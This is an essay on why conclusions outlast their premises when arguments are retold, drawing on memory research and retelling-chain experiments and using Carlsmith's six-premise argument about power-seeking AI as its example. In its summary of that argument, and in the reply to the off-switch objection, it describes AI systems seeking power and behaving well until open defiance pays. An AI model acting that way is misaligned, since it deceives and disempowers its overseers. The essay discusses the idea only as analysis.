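# Why conclusions outlast premises when multi-step arguments are retold

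## What a multi-step argument is and how it can lose its steps

When people pass on an argument, they often repeat its conclusion and leave out some or all of the reasons for it. After enough retellings, a claim can spread widely among people who have never heard the argument for it. Long arguments are the most likely to lose steps because they have more of them, and arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe tend to be long. Two bodies of research are relevant to this problem. Philosophers who study argument have worked out how premises and conclusions are related, and psychologists, since Frederic Bartlett's work of 1932, have run experiments on how material changes as it is retold from one person to the next.

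The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) describes an argument as a structure in which premises support a conclusion. True premises may guarantee that the conclusion is true, or only make it more probable. A multi-step argument has several premises and often intermediate conclusions, which follow from some of the premises and help support the final conclusion. A step is any premise or inference that leads to the final conclusion. A bare conclusion is one that someone holds or passes on without the steps that supported it.

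### Carlsmith's six premises

A good example of a multi-step argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimates how likely it is that by 2070 humanity will have permanently lost power to AI systems it no longer controls. He means systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and have a fairly accurate picture of what gaining power would allow them to do. He breaks the argument into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true.

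| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
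| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: it destroys humanity's long-term potential. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to about 5%, and says he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes of the same kind that do not fit every premise. He treats the figure as uncertain, and when he replaced his best guesses with low and high ones, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

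In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note has no new figures for the six premises, so a reader cannot tell from it which ones he had changed his mind about. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), a post about his move to a company that builds advanced AI, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology will destroy the future of the human species. This claim is broader and comes without the 2070 date or a list of premises.

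### Linked premises and independent reasons

Carlsmith multiplies because he needs all six premises. If nobody ever has a strong incentive to build such systems, the other five do not establish his conclusion. Philosophers call premises linked when they support a conclusion only together, and convergent, or independent, when each lends some support by itself. *Linked Argumentation*, an entry from the French national research organisation CNRS, gives a simple example of a linked premise: "all members of this society are over 30 years old". This supports a conclusion about a particular person's age only when combined with the premise that the person is a member.

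Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, also lists the serial structure, in which a premise supports an intermediate conclusion and that conclusion supports another. Carlsmith's report contains all of these structures. The six premises are linked. Premise 2 is also an intermediate conclusion, and he gives three largely independent reasons for it, so a reader who rejects one still has the other two: the ability to plan is useful for many tasks people want done, the available techniques may push developers towards systems that plan, and planning may emerge as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated.

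It can be hard to say which structure an argument has. Yu takes an example from the philosopher James Freeman: his swimming suit is wet, his hair is plastered down, therefore he has been swimming. A reader can reasonably take the two observations as a joint case or as two separate hints. David Hitchcock, in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014), allows that there may be no fact about which structure some arguments have.

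One common test is to suspend a premise, treating it as neither proved nor refuted, and see whether the conclusion still has any support. Yu objects that tests of this kind go wrong when the premises are false. Suppose someone argues that an air conditioner is better than a fan because it is cheaper and because it is easier to install. Both premises are false, but they look like separate reasons. If either is suspended, the other supports nothing, so the test wrongly classes them as linked. The objection is fair if the aim is to classify arguments, but the test still describes well the position of someone who hears a retold argument. A premise dropped in the retelling is missing rather than refuted, and what matters is how much support the conclusion has without it.

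Carlsmith's argument fails without premise 3, but its conclusion might still be true. He notes that somebody might deploy a dangerous system unintentionally, or build one out of scientific curiosity, so he treats his estimate as a lower bound. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which all six conditions must hold, with one by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in which any of several conditions is enough for catastrophe. Two people can also accept the same claim for very different reasons. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but his own figures for a three-premise version of the argument came to 77%.

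### The arithmetic of loss

Suppose people retell Carlsmith's argument in a chain, and each statement in it has an illustrative probability of 0.9 of surviving each retelling, independently of the others. After three retellings, the conclusion survives with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. All six premises survive with probability 0.9¹⁸, or about 0.15, because each of the six must survive three retellings. In general, if each statement survives a retelling with probability *p*, the conclusion survives *n* retellings with probability *pⁿ*, and all *k* premises survive with probability *pᵏⁿ*. The conclusion is more likely to survive than the complete argument because it is a single statement, even though it is no easier to remember than any one premise.

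Carlsmith also multiplies probabilities, but his 5% is the probability that all six premises are true, whereas the 0.15 is the probability that a listener three retellings away hears all six, whether or not they are true.

In a thousand separate lines of retelling, each three retellings long, the conclusion arrives in about 729. It arrives with all six premises in about 109 of those, and with at least one missing in the other 620. Even so, between four and five of the six premises get through on average, and the conclusion arrives with none in fewer than one line in a thousand. The arithmetic therefore easily explains why some premises go missing, but not why a conclusion would lose all of its premises, at least over a few retellings. For that to happen, premises would have to be much more likely to be lost than conclusions, or people would have to drop many of them at once.

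How much a missing step matters depends on the argument's structure. If Carlsmith's six statements were independent reasons, a listener who received any one of them would have some support for the conclusion, and the probability of receiving at least one is above 0.999. When the premises are linked, the listener needs all of them.

One could protect the argument by shortening it. Carlsmith's appendix has a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product is again about 5%. All three premises survive three retellings with probability 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, compared with 0.15 for the longer version. But Carlsmith warns that an argument with very few premises can hide how many separate things have to be true. He also warns that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise tends to push the product down, whether or not it should.

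The calculation rests on assumptions that real retellings break, and in each case one can work out roughly how much difference it makes.

The 0.15 probability that all the premises survive holds only if they are lost independently, so that losing one makes the speaker no more likely to lose another. If premises tend to survive or vanish together, as they might when a speaker either follows the whole argument or does not, the probability of keeping them all is higher. It can reach 0.73, the probability for a single statement, in which case the conclusion is no more likely to survive than the full set of premises.

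The calculation also leaves out the possibility that speakers restore missing premises, which matters more when the missing step is obvious. A speaker who has forgotten premise 2 may see that the argument needs something about incentives and put it back. If speakers restored half of the premises they lost, each premise would survive a retelling with probability 0.95, and all six would survive three retellings with probability about 0.40.

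Finally, the calculation assumes that each listener has only one source. Someone who hears the argument through two separate lines of retelling can fill the gaps in one from the other. With the other assumptions unchanged, the probability of ending up with all six premises rises from 0.15 to about 0.63. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that gives some experimental support for the benefit of a second source. Material was passed on better when people learned once from each of two demonstrators than when they learned twice from the same one.

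### How researchers study retelling

The standard experiment is the retelling chain, also known as a transmission chain or serial reproduction, which Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, likens to the children's game of telephone. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, credit the method to Bartlett and describe how it works. The first participant reads or hears some material and then tries to recall it. The second participant receives that recalled version instead of the original and tries to recall it, and so on. Each position in the chain is a generation. Researchers start several chains from the same original, because a change in one chain may be an accident, whereas the same change in most of them points to a shared tendency in how people retell things. They then track what changes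 from generation to generation, or compare how fast different kinds of content disappear. In a recent protocol, *Does prestige bias influence the recall and transmission of COVID-19-related information?*, participants do a distraction task between reading and recall, and each experimental condition has 16 chains of four people. Bartlett's own chains ended in much shorter texts that kept little beyond the gist, the general meaning without the wording and details.

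### Four different outcomes

A chain of this kind shows only whether a statement appears in the next person's version. "The conclusion survived" can mean at least four things, so it is easy to read too much into that result.

The conclusion may survive intact or in altered form. In Carlsmith's case, a listener who kept it intact would come away with roughly the claim that there is about a 5% chance that power-seeking AI will have caused an existential catastrophe by 2070. "AI will probably kill us all" recognisably derives from that claim, but the probability has gone up, the date has gone, and a permanent loss of power has turned into death. Some alterations are harder to spot. Carlsmith gives a 40% chance to premise 5, that humanity loses power, if premises 1 to 4 are true. A speaker who forgets that condition will report the 40% as Carlsmith's overall estimate of the chance that AI disempowers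 humanity, which is about seven times the 5.4% that Carlsmith's figures imply.

People can repeat Carlsmith's conclusion word for word and think it absurd, or believe it without remembering where it came from. A transcript of what they passed on therefore can't show whether they believe it. To measure belief, a researcher has to ask them how far they agree, ideally before and after they hear the argument.

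The remaining outcome is that people can evaluate and defend the conclusion. Evaluating it means knowing which facts would count for or against it. Suppose a laboratory finds a cheap and reliable way to detect, before release, whether a system would seek power. Anyone who knows premises 3 and 4 can see that this is good news and roughly which part of the argument it affects. Someone who knows only the 5% figure can't tell whether to lower it to 4%, to 1%, or not at all. Defending the conclusion means answering objections, for instance that people would simply switch off a misbehaving system. That objection challenges premise 5, and Carlsmith replies that a system with long-term goals might have reason to behave well for a long time after deployment, until open defiance was worth the risk. In ordinary conversation, the difference between knowing the premises and knowing only the conclusion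 can stay hidden for years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argumentation begins only when somebody asks for further support or the speaker sees a need for it, and many claims are repeated without anyone asking.

These outcomes don't always occur together. Derex and colleagues point out that content can drop out because people paid it no attention, forgot it, or chose not to pass it on. A speaker who leaves out premise 5 to save time may still be able to defend it. Someone who has forgotten Carlsmith's reply to the off-switch objection would fail a recall test on that step, but may think of the reply again as soon as a friend raises the objection.

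## Why memory keeps the gist and drops the steps

People forget the exact words and numbers of a message much sooner than they forget what it meant to them, so statements do not all have the same chance of surviving a retelling. If each had a 0.9 chance, some of Carlsmith's premises would be lost, but his conclusion would hardly ever survive alone. If a conclusion counts as meaning and its premises count as detail, people will forget the premises much sooner. It is less clear that arguments divide this way, and two theories of memory bear on the question.

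### Two memories of the same message

The central claim of fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, is that people form two separate memories of the same message. As Reyna explains in *A new intuitionism* (2012), verbatim memory holds the exact words, numbers or pictures, and gist memory holds the meaning. *Developing a gist-extraction typology based on journalistic lead writing*, a paper on news about food risks, illustrates the difference with three rectangles in a row, A, B and C, which measure 30, 20 and 10 centimetres from left to right. Someone with a verbatim memory knows the three sizes, while someone with a gist memory may know only that A is larger than B and B is larger than C, or simply that the rectangles get smaller towards the right.

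Reyna argues that people form memories of a message's wording and its meaning at the same time, each directly from the message, whereas psychologists used to think that people took in the wording first, extracted the meaning from it and then let the wording fade. When experimenters flash the word "doctor" too briefly to register, people still process "nurse" faster afterwards, so they took in some of the meaning without registering the word. People can also store nonsense syllables, which have no meaning, but the memory soon fades.

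People also retrieve the two memories separately. Suppose someone reads "The bird is in the cage" and "The cage is under the table", and is later asked whether they also read "The bird is under the table". They can correctly answer no from verbatim memory, but may say yes if they rely on gist, because the sentence is true of the scene. Reyna and Kiernan (1994), in *Development of Gist Versus Verbatim Memory in Sentence Recognition*, tested children on sentences about spatial and linear relationships, both immediately and a week later. When the researchers told the children to accept only sentences they had seen, the children's memory for the premises was unrelated to how often they mistook a true inference for a sentence they had read.

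Whether people who recognise a sentence also accept an inference from it depends on how well they remember the wording. According to Reyna, people tested after a week who accepted an original sentence also tended to accept the matching inference, because by then they were judging both by gist. When repetition and quick testing had kept the wording fresh, people who recognised the original were more likely to reject the inference.

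Verbatim memories fade sooner than gist memories. *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* gives the example of someone who has read the words "pine", "oak" and "willow". While they still remember the exact words, they can tell that "maple" was not among them. Later, when they remember only the gist, that the list named some trees, they may well accept "maple" as a word they read.

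Not all memory researchers attribute errors like this to gist. *The Deese/Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion in short-term memory* describes the main alternative, in which reading "bed", "rest" and "awake" activates the associated word "sleep" until it feels familiar. The two explanations are compatible, though Reyna argues that association alone can't account for how stable such false memories are over time. The difference matters for arguments because a person can associate AI with catastrophe without understanding anything about how AI would cause it.

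Finally, adults prefer to reason from gist whenever a task allows it, and they start with the simplest gist that might be enough. When choosing between two medical programmes, for example, they first consider whether each saves some lives or none. If that does not distinguish the programmes, they compare which saves more, and they turn to more precise information only if that also fails.

### Four days of forgetting

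*Sentence Memory* (Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues, 1990) analyses an experiment by Susan Zimny that shows how unevenly people forget. Zimny wrote 18 texts of about 150 to 200 words on routine events, such as a man called Nick going to the movies. Separate groups took a recognition test straight after reading, 40 minutes later, two days later or four days later. For each text, they judged whether they had seen each of five sentences before: an original sentence, a paraphrase that changed a word or the word order, an inference that readers reliably draw from the text, a new sentence that fit the story, and a new sentence that was out of place. Zimny prepared three versions of the texts so that the same sentence could be an original for one reader and a paraphrase or an inference for another.

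The researchers estimated what people still remembered by subtracting one recognition score from another. Readers who accept original sentences more often than paraphrases must remember some of the wording. If they accept paraphrases more often than inferences, they must remember what the text stated. If they accept inferences more often than new sentences that merely fit the story, they must remember the situation the text described. The scores also corrected for people's growing tendency to say yes as time passed.

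People showed memory for the text's wording only in the immediate test. Their memory for what the text stated was strong at first and then weakened, though some remained after four days. Their memory for the situation it described stayed high throughout. These differences in forgetting were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

For arguments, the most important result is the decline in memory for what the text stated. A premise is a claim the speaker stated as a reason, and people who remember only the situation can no longer tell which claims the speaker made and which they inferred themselves.

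Nick's trip to the movies was an easy case because readers already knew what such trips involve. A reader of Carlsmith has no comparable routine to rely on. Kintsch and colleagues also warn that forgetting rates depend on the material and the task. In other experiments, people have remembered the wording of a text for a long time, or have forgotten the situation it described.

### Reasoning without remembering the premises

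Children's answers in a simple reasoning task were statistically independent of their memory for its premises, as Chapman and Lindenberger (1992) recount in *Transitivity Judgments, Memory for Premises, and Models of Children's Reasoning*. The children had to infer that stick A is longer than stick C from the premises that A is longer than B and B is longer than C. Those who remembered the premises were no more likely to be right than those who had forgotten them. Of the developmental researchers Brainerd and Kingma (1984) informally surveyed, 71% expected a strong or moderate correlation. Brainerd and Kingma concluded that children reasoned from a fuzzy trace such as "Things get bigger toward the right" and did not need the separate comparisons. *Explaining "Memory Free" Reasoning* extends the claim to children's logical, mathematical and pragmatic inferences.

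Chapman and Lindenberger objected that the children may not have used the premises. In Brainerd and Kingma's version of the task, the sticks stood in order of length, so a child could tell the answer from their positions. Without that cue, the task was harder, and adding premises affected how well children did. Children also explained their answers by citing the comparisons instead of the positions.

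Reyna and Brainerd replied that other researchers' data showed the same independence in tasks of a different design. They also argued that a child who uses a row of sticks can still be reasoning, just as someone who uses a scratch pad can still add. Chapman and Lindenberger answered that the row is more like a pile of objects that lets people count the total instead of adding.

Chapman and Lindenberger also showed that a group average can hide the children who do reason from the premises. In an invented example, 10 out of 100 children combine the premises, so they remember them and answer correctly. The other 90 use another method, and each has an 80% chance of remembering the premises and an independent 80% chance of answering correctly. Among the children who remember the premises, about 82% will be right, compared with 80% of those who have forgotten them. No experiment of ordinary size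 could detect that difference, although a tenth of the children depend entirely on the premises. They found that the assumptions behind this mixed model were reasonable for their data from 120 children in the first three school grades.

More recent evidence also suggests that inference depends partly on memory for the premises. Wright (2020), in *Towards a resolution of some outstanding issues in transitive research*, gave 77 seven-year-olds a series of three items and 44 others a series of five, with repeated training on the longer one. In both tasks, the best predictor of a correct inference was memory for one of its two premises, the one about the smaller pair.

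Both camps accept that reasoning sometimes depends on memory for the premises, as it should when there is no shortcut and people have to combine the premises themselves. But memory and reasoning can also be correlated because people answer both kinds of question from the same gist, and so tend to get both right or both wrong. Reyna and Kiernan found a positive correlation when they told children to attend to gist. In a case like that, understanding the material may produce both the accurate memory and the good reasoning, without one causing the other.

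### How readers reduce a text to its gist

In *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production* (1978), Walter Kintsch and Teun van Dijk had already proposed a more mechanical account of where a gist comes from. They break a text into propositions, roughly its simplest statements, and describe three rules for condensing them. Readers drop any proposition that is not needed to interpret a later one (deletion). They replace specific propositions with a more general one (generalisation). They also replace a series of facts with a larger fact that the series normally leads to or forms part of (construction), so that choosing goods, queuing and paying become "shopping". Readers can apply the rules again to the result, until little more than a title is left.

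What counts as relevant depends on the reader's goals and expectations, which Kintsch and van Dijk call a schema. People who read a research report expect to find a purpose, a method and results, and they keep the statements that describe them. Most people read the stories in Boccaccio's *Decameron* for the plot, but someone who reads them to learn about the role of women in fourteenth-century Italy will form a different gist.

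Earlier studies had found that people recalled statements high in a text's structure two or three times as well as statements low in it. The researchers put a paragraph's topic at the top, the statements directly connected to it on the next level, and so on. Kintsch and van Dijk suggest that readers repeatedly return to the high-level statements as they connect new sentences to earlier ones, which gives those statements more chances to enter long-term memory. If a statement has a chance *p* of being available later each time a reader processes it, its chance after the reader has processed it *k* times is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

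Kintsch and van Dijk tried out their model on a 1,300-word report called "Bumperstickers and the Cops", about whether police in Los Angeles were ticketing students because of the Black Panther stickers on their cars. Thirty-one students recalled the report immediately, 32 others after a month, and 24 others after three months. For the report's first paragraph, Kintsch and van Dijk estimated how likely people were to reproduce a detail and how likely they were to reproduce a statement that belonged to the gist. Both estimates are for a statement that a reader has processed once.

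| Probability of reproducing | Immediately | After 1 month | After 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detail | 0.099 | 0.032 | 0.018 |
| A statement in the gist | 0.391 | 0.309 | 0.321 |

Over three months, the likelihood that a detail would appear fell by a factor of more than five, while the likelihood for a gist statement fell by a factor of only about 1.2. Kintsch and van Dijk concluded that people forgot details about four times as fast as gist. These figures come from one paragraph of one text, and they concede that their tests "fall far short of a serious empirical evaluation".

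Another 30 students read only the first paragraph and recalled it immediately. They could not have known that it came from a research report, and they reproduced details and gist statements about equally well, with probabilities of 0.33 and 0.30. So people don't always recall gist better than details. They may do so only when the text is long enough to require condensing and they know what kind of text it is. Readers might therefore remember the premises of a short argument much better than those of a long one, and not only because there are fewer to remember.

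As time went on, the share of people's recall that reproduced the text fell from 72% to 48%, while the share they had rebuilt from general knowledge almost doubled. Errors made up no more than about 1% at any delay. Kintsch and van Dijk suspect that some of the statements they scored as memories were actually good guesses.

### Conclusion or reason

Neither theory equates the gist of an argument with its conclusion. In the bird example, the gist is a scene with a bird in a cage and the cage under a table. Anyone who remembers the scene can state both premises as well as the conclusion. In the stick example, the gist is that the sticks get bigger towards the right, which is closer to the reason A is longer than C than to the conclusion that it is. Children who reason from this gist no longer remember the premises as separate statements, but they remember enough to work them out again.

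Gist can also include causes. *Predicting User Engagement in Health Misinformation Correction on Social Media Platforms*, a study of fact-checking in Taiwan, counts causal relations as part of a message's gist. It also cites earlier work claiming that briefly explaining why something is false has more lasting benefits than only labeling it "false". If that holds for arguments too, a short reason may be worth adding to a conclusion even when there is no time for all the premises.

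Reyna describes a hierarchy of gists for the same material, from the meaning of a single word up to inferences that draw on general knowledge. Someone who has heard Carlsmith's argument might store both "AI could take over" and "people will build AI they can't control". Which one they use depends on the task. "AI could take over" is enough to answer a pollster who asks whether AI worries them, but it doesn't help them answer a friend who objects that people would switch the system off.

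The preference for the simplest gist therefore concerns what people use, and they may remember more. A speaker who still knows the reason but answers a simple question with a simple gist passes on only the conclusion.

According to Kintsch and van Dijk, what readers keep from a text depends on what kind of text they think it is. They list argument structure, along with stories and research reports, among the conventional forms that readers know. People who read Carlsmith's report as an argument should treat the premises as relevant and keep some of them. People who read it as a forecast have more reason to keep only the outcome, and perhaps the number.

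### What should remain of the six premises

Fuzzy-trace theory's clearest prediction is that people will forget Carlsmith's figures early, because the 65%, the $1 trillion and the 2070 date are verbatim details. It is harder to predict what will replace the 5%. Reyna points out that a 20% chance of rain is low while a 20% chance of a heart attack is high, and that people sometimes class a small amount as nothing. One listener could take a 5% chance of existential catastrophe to mean that catastrophe is alarmingly likely, and another that it won't happen. After forgetting the figure, they would disagree about the conclusion.

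Of the premises, listeners will probably remember whatever made the argument make sense to them. For example, they might remember that people will have strong incentives to build systems they don't know how to control, which combines premises 2 and 3. This gist can be enough to update the estimate. If new research halved the probability of premise 3 and left the probabilities of the other premises unchanged, someone who remembered the 5% figure and that the argument fails unless control is hard could halve the estimate to about 2.5% without recalling the other premises.

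Kintsch and van Dijk's deletion rule protects statements that readers need in order to understand later ones, but a statement can support a later one without being needed to understand it. Premise 4 is about deployed systems, so readers need to know that such systems exist. Premise 5 refers back to the power-seeking in premise 4, and premise 6 refers back to the loss of power in premise 5. But readers can understand premise 4 without knowing about the incentives in premise 2 or the technical difficulty in premise 3. The rule therefore lets readers drop the two premises that do most to explain why the catastrophe would happen.

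Generalisation could then turn "more than $1 trillion of damage" into "enormous damage", and construction could turn premises 4 to 6 into "AI takes over". That would leave a very short story in which somebody builds advanced AI and it takes over. In experiments, retold stories have shifted from low-level actions towards higher-level goals, a related change known as hierarchical bias.

None of the three rules would produce "AI will probably kill us all", because Kintsch and van Dijk require a gist to follow from the text, and that claim does not follow from anything in Carlsmith's report. But they allow that real readers sometimes infer a gist from incomplete information, so the exaggeration could arise then, or later, when somebody tries to rebuild the argument from the little they remember.

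The three-month figures from the bumper-sticker study give a rough idea of how much better a conclusion could be remembered than its premises. Suppose a reader condenses Carlsmith's argument in three rounds, keeping the conclusion every time but each of the six premises only in the first round. Three months later, the chance of reproducing the conclusion is 1 − (1 − 0.321)³, or about 0.69, and the chance of reproducing any given premise is 0.32. If the premises are remembered or forgotten independently, the reader reproduces all six with probability 0.001 and none of them with probability 0.10. If the reader treats the premises as details, the probability of reproducing none rises to 0.90.

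About 7% of first retellings would then contain the conclusion without any premises if readers treated the premises as gist, and about 62% would if they treated them as details. When premises and conclusion were equally likely to survive, the figure was below 0.1% even after three retellings. A paragraph about traffic tickets is not a reliable guide to the true rate for arguments, but unequal memory could plausibly remove all the premises in a single retelling. Readers might also keep believing the conclusion after forgetting the reasons, but these figures concern only recall.

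### The case for gist, and where a gist comes from

Reyna regards gist as the useful part of a message. She argues that good decisions in law, medicine and public health rely mainly on it, and that people depend on it more as they grow up and gain expertise. Being able to recite a textbook doesn't show that someone understands it. Exact memory can even impair reasoning. In problems where the numbers pointed to a wrong answer and the overall meaning supported the right one, people who remembered the numbers less well reasoned better, and removing the numbers improved performance.

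Health researchers have applied this idea. *The effect of a supplementary (‘gist-based’) information leaflet on colorectal cancer knowledge* describes a leaflet that uses "most people" where a conventional one might give only "98 out of 100". The paper also cites two randomised trials in which material that emphasised the right gist improved people's comprehension.

This is a good case for telling people what a number means, but it covers only part of what a listener loses when an argument is retold without its steps. Reyna's evidence that numbers can do harm comes from problems whose numbers suggested the wrong answer, whereas Carlsmith's estimate is made up of his probabilities. A leaflet's author also knows the evidence and chooses the gist carefully, but in a chain of retellings each speaker chooses it again, often without having seen the original.

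A gist can also be clear and memorable but wrong. Reyna reports that relying on meaning distorts memory and reasoning, and that these distortions increase from childhood to adulthood. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* cites studies in which emphasising the gist increased people's understanding, confidence and trust, though the added confidence is welcome only if the gist is accurate. The Taiwanese study uses the same theory to explain why people readily share misinformation, which often has a clear core message and a causal explanation.

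A gist can also come from the listener rather than the message. Reyna includes in it what information means to people in light of their life history and culture. *Proneness to false memory generation predicts pseudoscientific belief endorsement* cites evidence that people tend to misremember details in ways that fit their beliefs. Many people know stories in which machines rebel against their makers. If someone hears Carlsmith's argument and says a month later that machines will turn on us, they may be remembering the argument or a film. A listener who already thinks that technologists exaggerate could come away with only the gist that another technologist is exaggerating.

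This objection has little force against the laboratory experiments with single sentences, because people have no prior opinion about whether a particular bird is under a particular table. It is much stronger for subjects on which people already have views. A researcher could reduce the problem by asking people what they think before they hear the argument, and by testing for ideas they are unlikely to have held already. One good candidate, from Carlsmith's premise 3, is that a dangerous system may look attractive enough to deploy, whereas in most films about rebellious machines the danger is easier to see.

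## Retelling experiments with stories and everyday events

Memory experiments usually test one person at a time, but in a retelling chain each person passes their errors on to the next. Frederic Bartlett, a psychologist at Cambridge, described his experiments with such chains most fully in his 1932 book *Remembering*. He later recalled, perhaps inaccurately, that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had given him the idea by mentioning a game called Russian Scandal.

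### Bartlett's chains

Bartlett's best-known text is "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story of about 330 words. Two young men from Egulac are hunting seals when a war party arrives by canoe, and one of them goes along to the fight. There, a warrior says that the young man has been hit. He feels nothing, and decides that his companions are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone what happened. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies. Bartlett chose the story because it came from a culture very unlike that of his participants, and he expected them to change it.

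Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *Experimental and theoretical models of human cultural evolution*, describe how the British participants lost details such as names and turned the black thing that left the dying man's mouth into his soul leaving his body. The lost names are simple omissions, but the soul is an example of what Bartlett called assimilation, in which people change unfamiliar material to fit what they already know. Anyone who checks only whether each original statement is still there will miss this change, because in the last version something still leaves the man's mouth or body.

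Bartlett also used a newspaper report of a cricket match. Most of his participants had been to English public schools and followed cricket closely, so he expected them to do very well, but he found that they had made "almost every possible error". Yet according to Mesoudi and Whiten, he found that people passed on folk stories more accurately than any other material, which he attributed to their knowing how such stories usually go. Knowing how a kind of text usually goes may help more than knowing its subject, since someone who follows cricket knows what can happen in a match but can't work out the score from that.

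Bartlett's analysis was informal. Kempe and Mesoudi point out that he and his followers asked open-ended questions about what changed and tended not to test specific hypotheses. He could show that stories became shorter and more conventional, but not how much faster one kind of statement disappeared than another. Later researchers have largely confirmed his general findings. In a more recent experiment, participants retold a neutral scientific description of human conception. Over successive retellings, the sperm became active and the egg passive, in line with gender stereotypes. So assimilation also affected a scientific description, which is closer to an argument than a folk tale is.

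In the Bayesian models of assimilation that Kempe and Mesoudi describe, each person combines what they hear with what they expected and passes on the result. In a simplified example, listeners to a retold forecast give the figure they hear a weight of 0.8 and their own expectation a weight of 0.2. If the original figure is *x* and everyone expects *e*, the figure after *n* retellings is *e* + 0.8ⁿ(*x* − *e*). Starting from Carlsmith's 5%, a chain of people who all expect 50% would reach 14% after one retelling and about 35% after five. If they all expected 0%, the figure would fall below 2% after five. In both cases, the figure drifts through small changes by each person, without anyone forgetting anything.

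### A strange story and a familiar one

In an experiment published in 2022, psychologists compared "The War of the Ghosts" with "The Vanishing Hitchhiker", an urban legend that goes back to the 1870s. In the legend, a doctor gives a girl a lift from a dangerous crossroads. When he reaches the address she gave him, the back seat is empty, and the man who opens the door says she was his daughter and died at that crossroads almost two years earlier. Bartlett had suggested that a story changes a great deal in retelling until it settles into a fairly fixed form. A legend that has already settled should therefore change less than a story new to its audience.

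The researchers arranged 80 psychology undergraduates in 16 chains of five. Each student read both stories and wrote each down from memory straight after reading it. The researchers then compared every version with its original, which they had broken into about 120 details and about 20 themes. A detail could be a single word, so "one", "night", "two", "young" and "men" counted as five. A theme was a broader point, such as whether the version mentioned a fishing or hunting trip.

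The legend was preserved slightly better. Averaged over all five generations, the students' versions contained 24% of its details and 21% of the details of "The War of the Ghosts". For themes, the difference between the stories was not statistically significant. The two stories also deteriorated at about the same rate. This is a problem for Bartlett's account, because if retelling turns a strange story into a conventional one, the strange story should have changed faster. The researchers took this result as a reason to doubt that a laboratory chain reproduces the way a real tradition develops.

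Themes survived much better than details. Participants in half the chains were told to be strictly accurate, and their versions contained about 64% of the themes and 25% of the details. In the other half, with more relaxed instructions, the figures were about 55% and 20%. The scoring accounts for some of the gap between themes and details, so the gap does not prove that people remember the general meaning and forget the rest. Each story had roughly six details for every theme, and a version could lose most of them and still get the theme across. If each detail survived independently with a probability of 0.25, at least one of any six would survive 82% of the time, and at least two would survive 47% of the time. The 64% for themes lies between these figures, so the gap might have been nearly as large even if people had no special memory for themes.

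This matters for arguments because premises are more like themes than details. A speaker can put a premise in different words, and it survives if the point is still there. On that reading, the more relevant result is that the students also lost themes, and kept losing them. The first generation reproduced significantly more themes than any later one, and the third reproduced more than the fifth, whereas the number of details did not fall significantly after the third generation.

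If every theme was equally likely to survive each retelling, the researchers' averages imply a survival chance of about 0.85 per retelling under the strict instructions and 0.81 under the relaxed ones. If premises survived at these rates, all six of Carlsmith's would remain after three retellings about 5% of the time under the strict instructions and 2% under the relaxed ones, compared with 15% at the illustrative rate of 0.9. But a conclusion with the same chance of survival would survive without any of its premises in fewer than 1% of cases. Story themes may be easier or harder to keep than premises.

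### Telling a police officer and telling a friend

The strict instructions told students to imagine giving a statement to a policeman, using the original words where possible and leaving a gap rather than guessing. The relaxed instructions told students to imagine telling a friend who had never heard the story, and assured them that nobody was testing their accuracy. Both groups wrote about the same number of words, but the relaxed group included less of the original. Looser wording probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since the researchers gave credit for synonyms.

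The students received these instructions only after reading the first of their two stories, so the instructions could not have affected how carefully they read that story. The first student in every chain also worked from the same originals, yet the strict group reproduced more details from the first generation on. So at least some of the relaxed students probably left out details they could have recalled. Someone retelling an argument can likewise leave out a premise they still remember, so the next person doesn't learn it from them.

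The audience itself may not have made the difference. The strict group had both an imagined policeman and an explicit order to be exact, and the order alone might have been enough. No one in the experiment had a real listener. Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, who studied rumours with the same method in the 1940s, conceded that people in ordinary life can question whoever tells them something, but added that they seldom do. The lack of a real listener is a serious limitation for arguments, because a single "why?" might bring back a premise that the speaker had left out.

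By the fourth generation, the strict group's advantage in details had disappeared. Part of the reason must be that careful tellers can't restore what earlier tellers omitted. The advantage would also become harder to see as both groups lost details. If each detail had about a 0.58 chance of surviving each strict retelling and a 0.51 chance of surviving each relaxed one, the averages would be close to the real ones. The gap between the groups would then be 7 percentage points in the first generation, 8 in the second and only 3 by the fifth, even though the strict chains would by then have almost twice as many of the original details. With only eight chains in each group, a gap of 3 points is easy to miss.

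The number of details levelled off from the third generation, so the real losses were not constant. By then, the students may have had only the core details that nearly everyone keeps, whatever the instructions. The researchers found no comparable sign that the advantage in themes wore off. If premises behave like themes, careful retelling could protect them for longer than it protects exact figures and dates.

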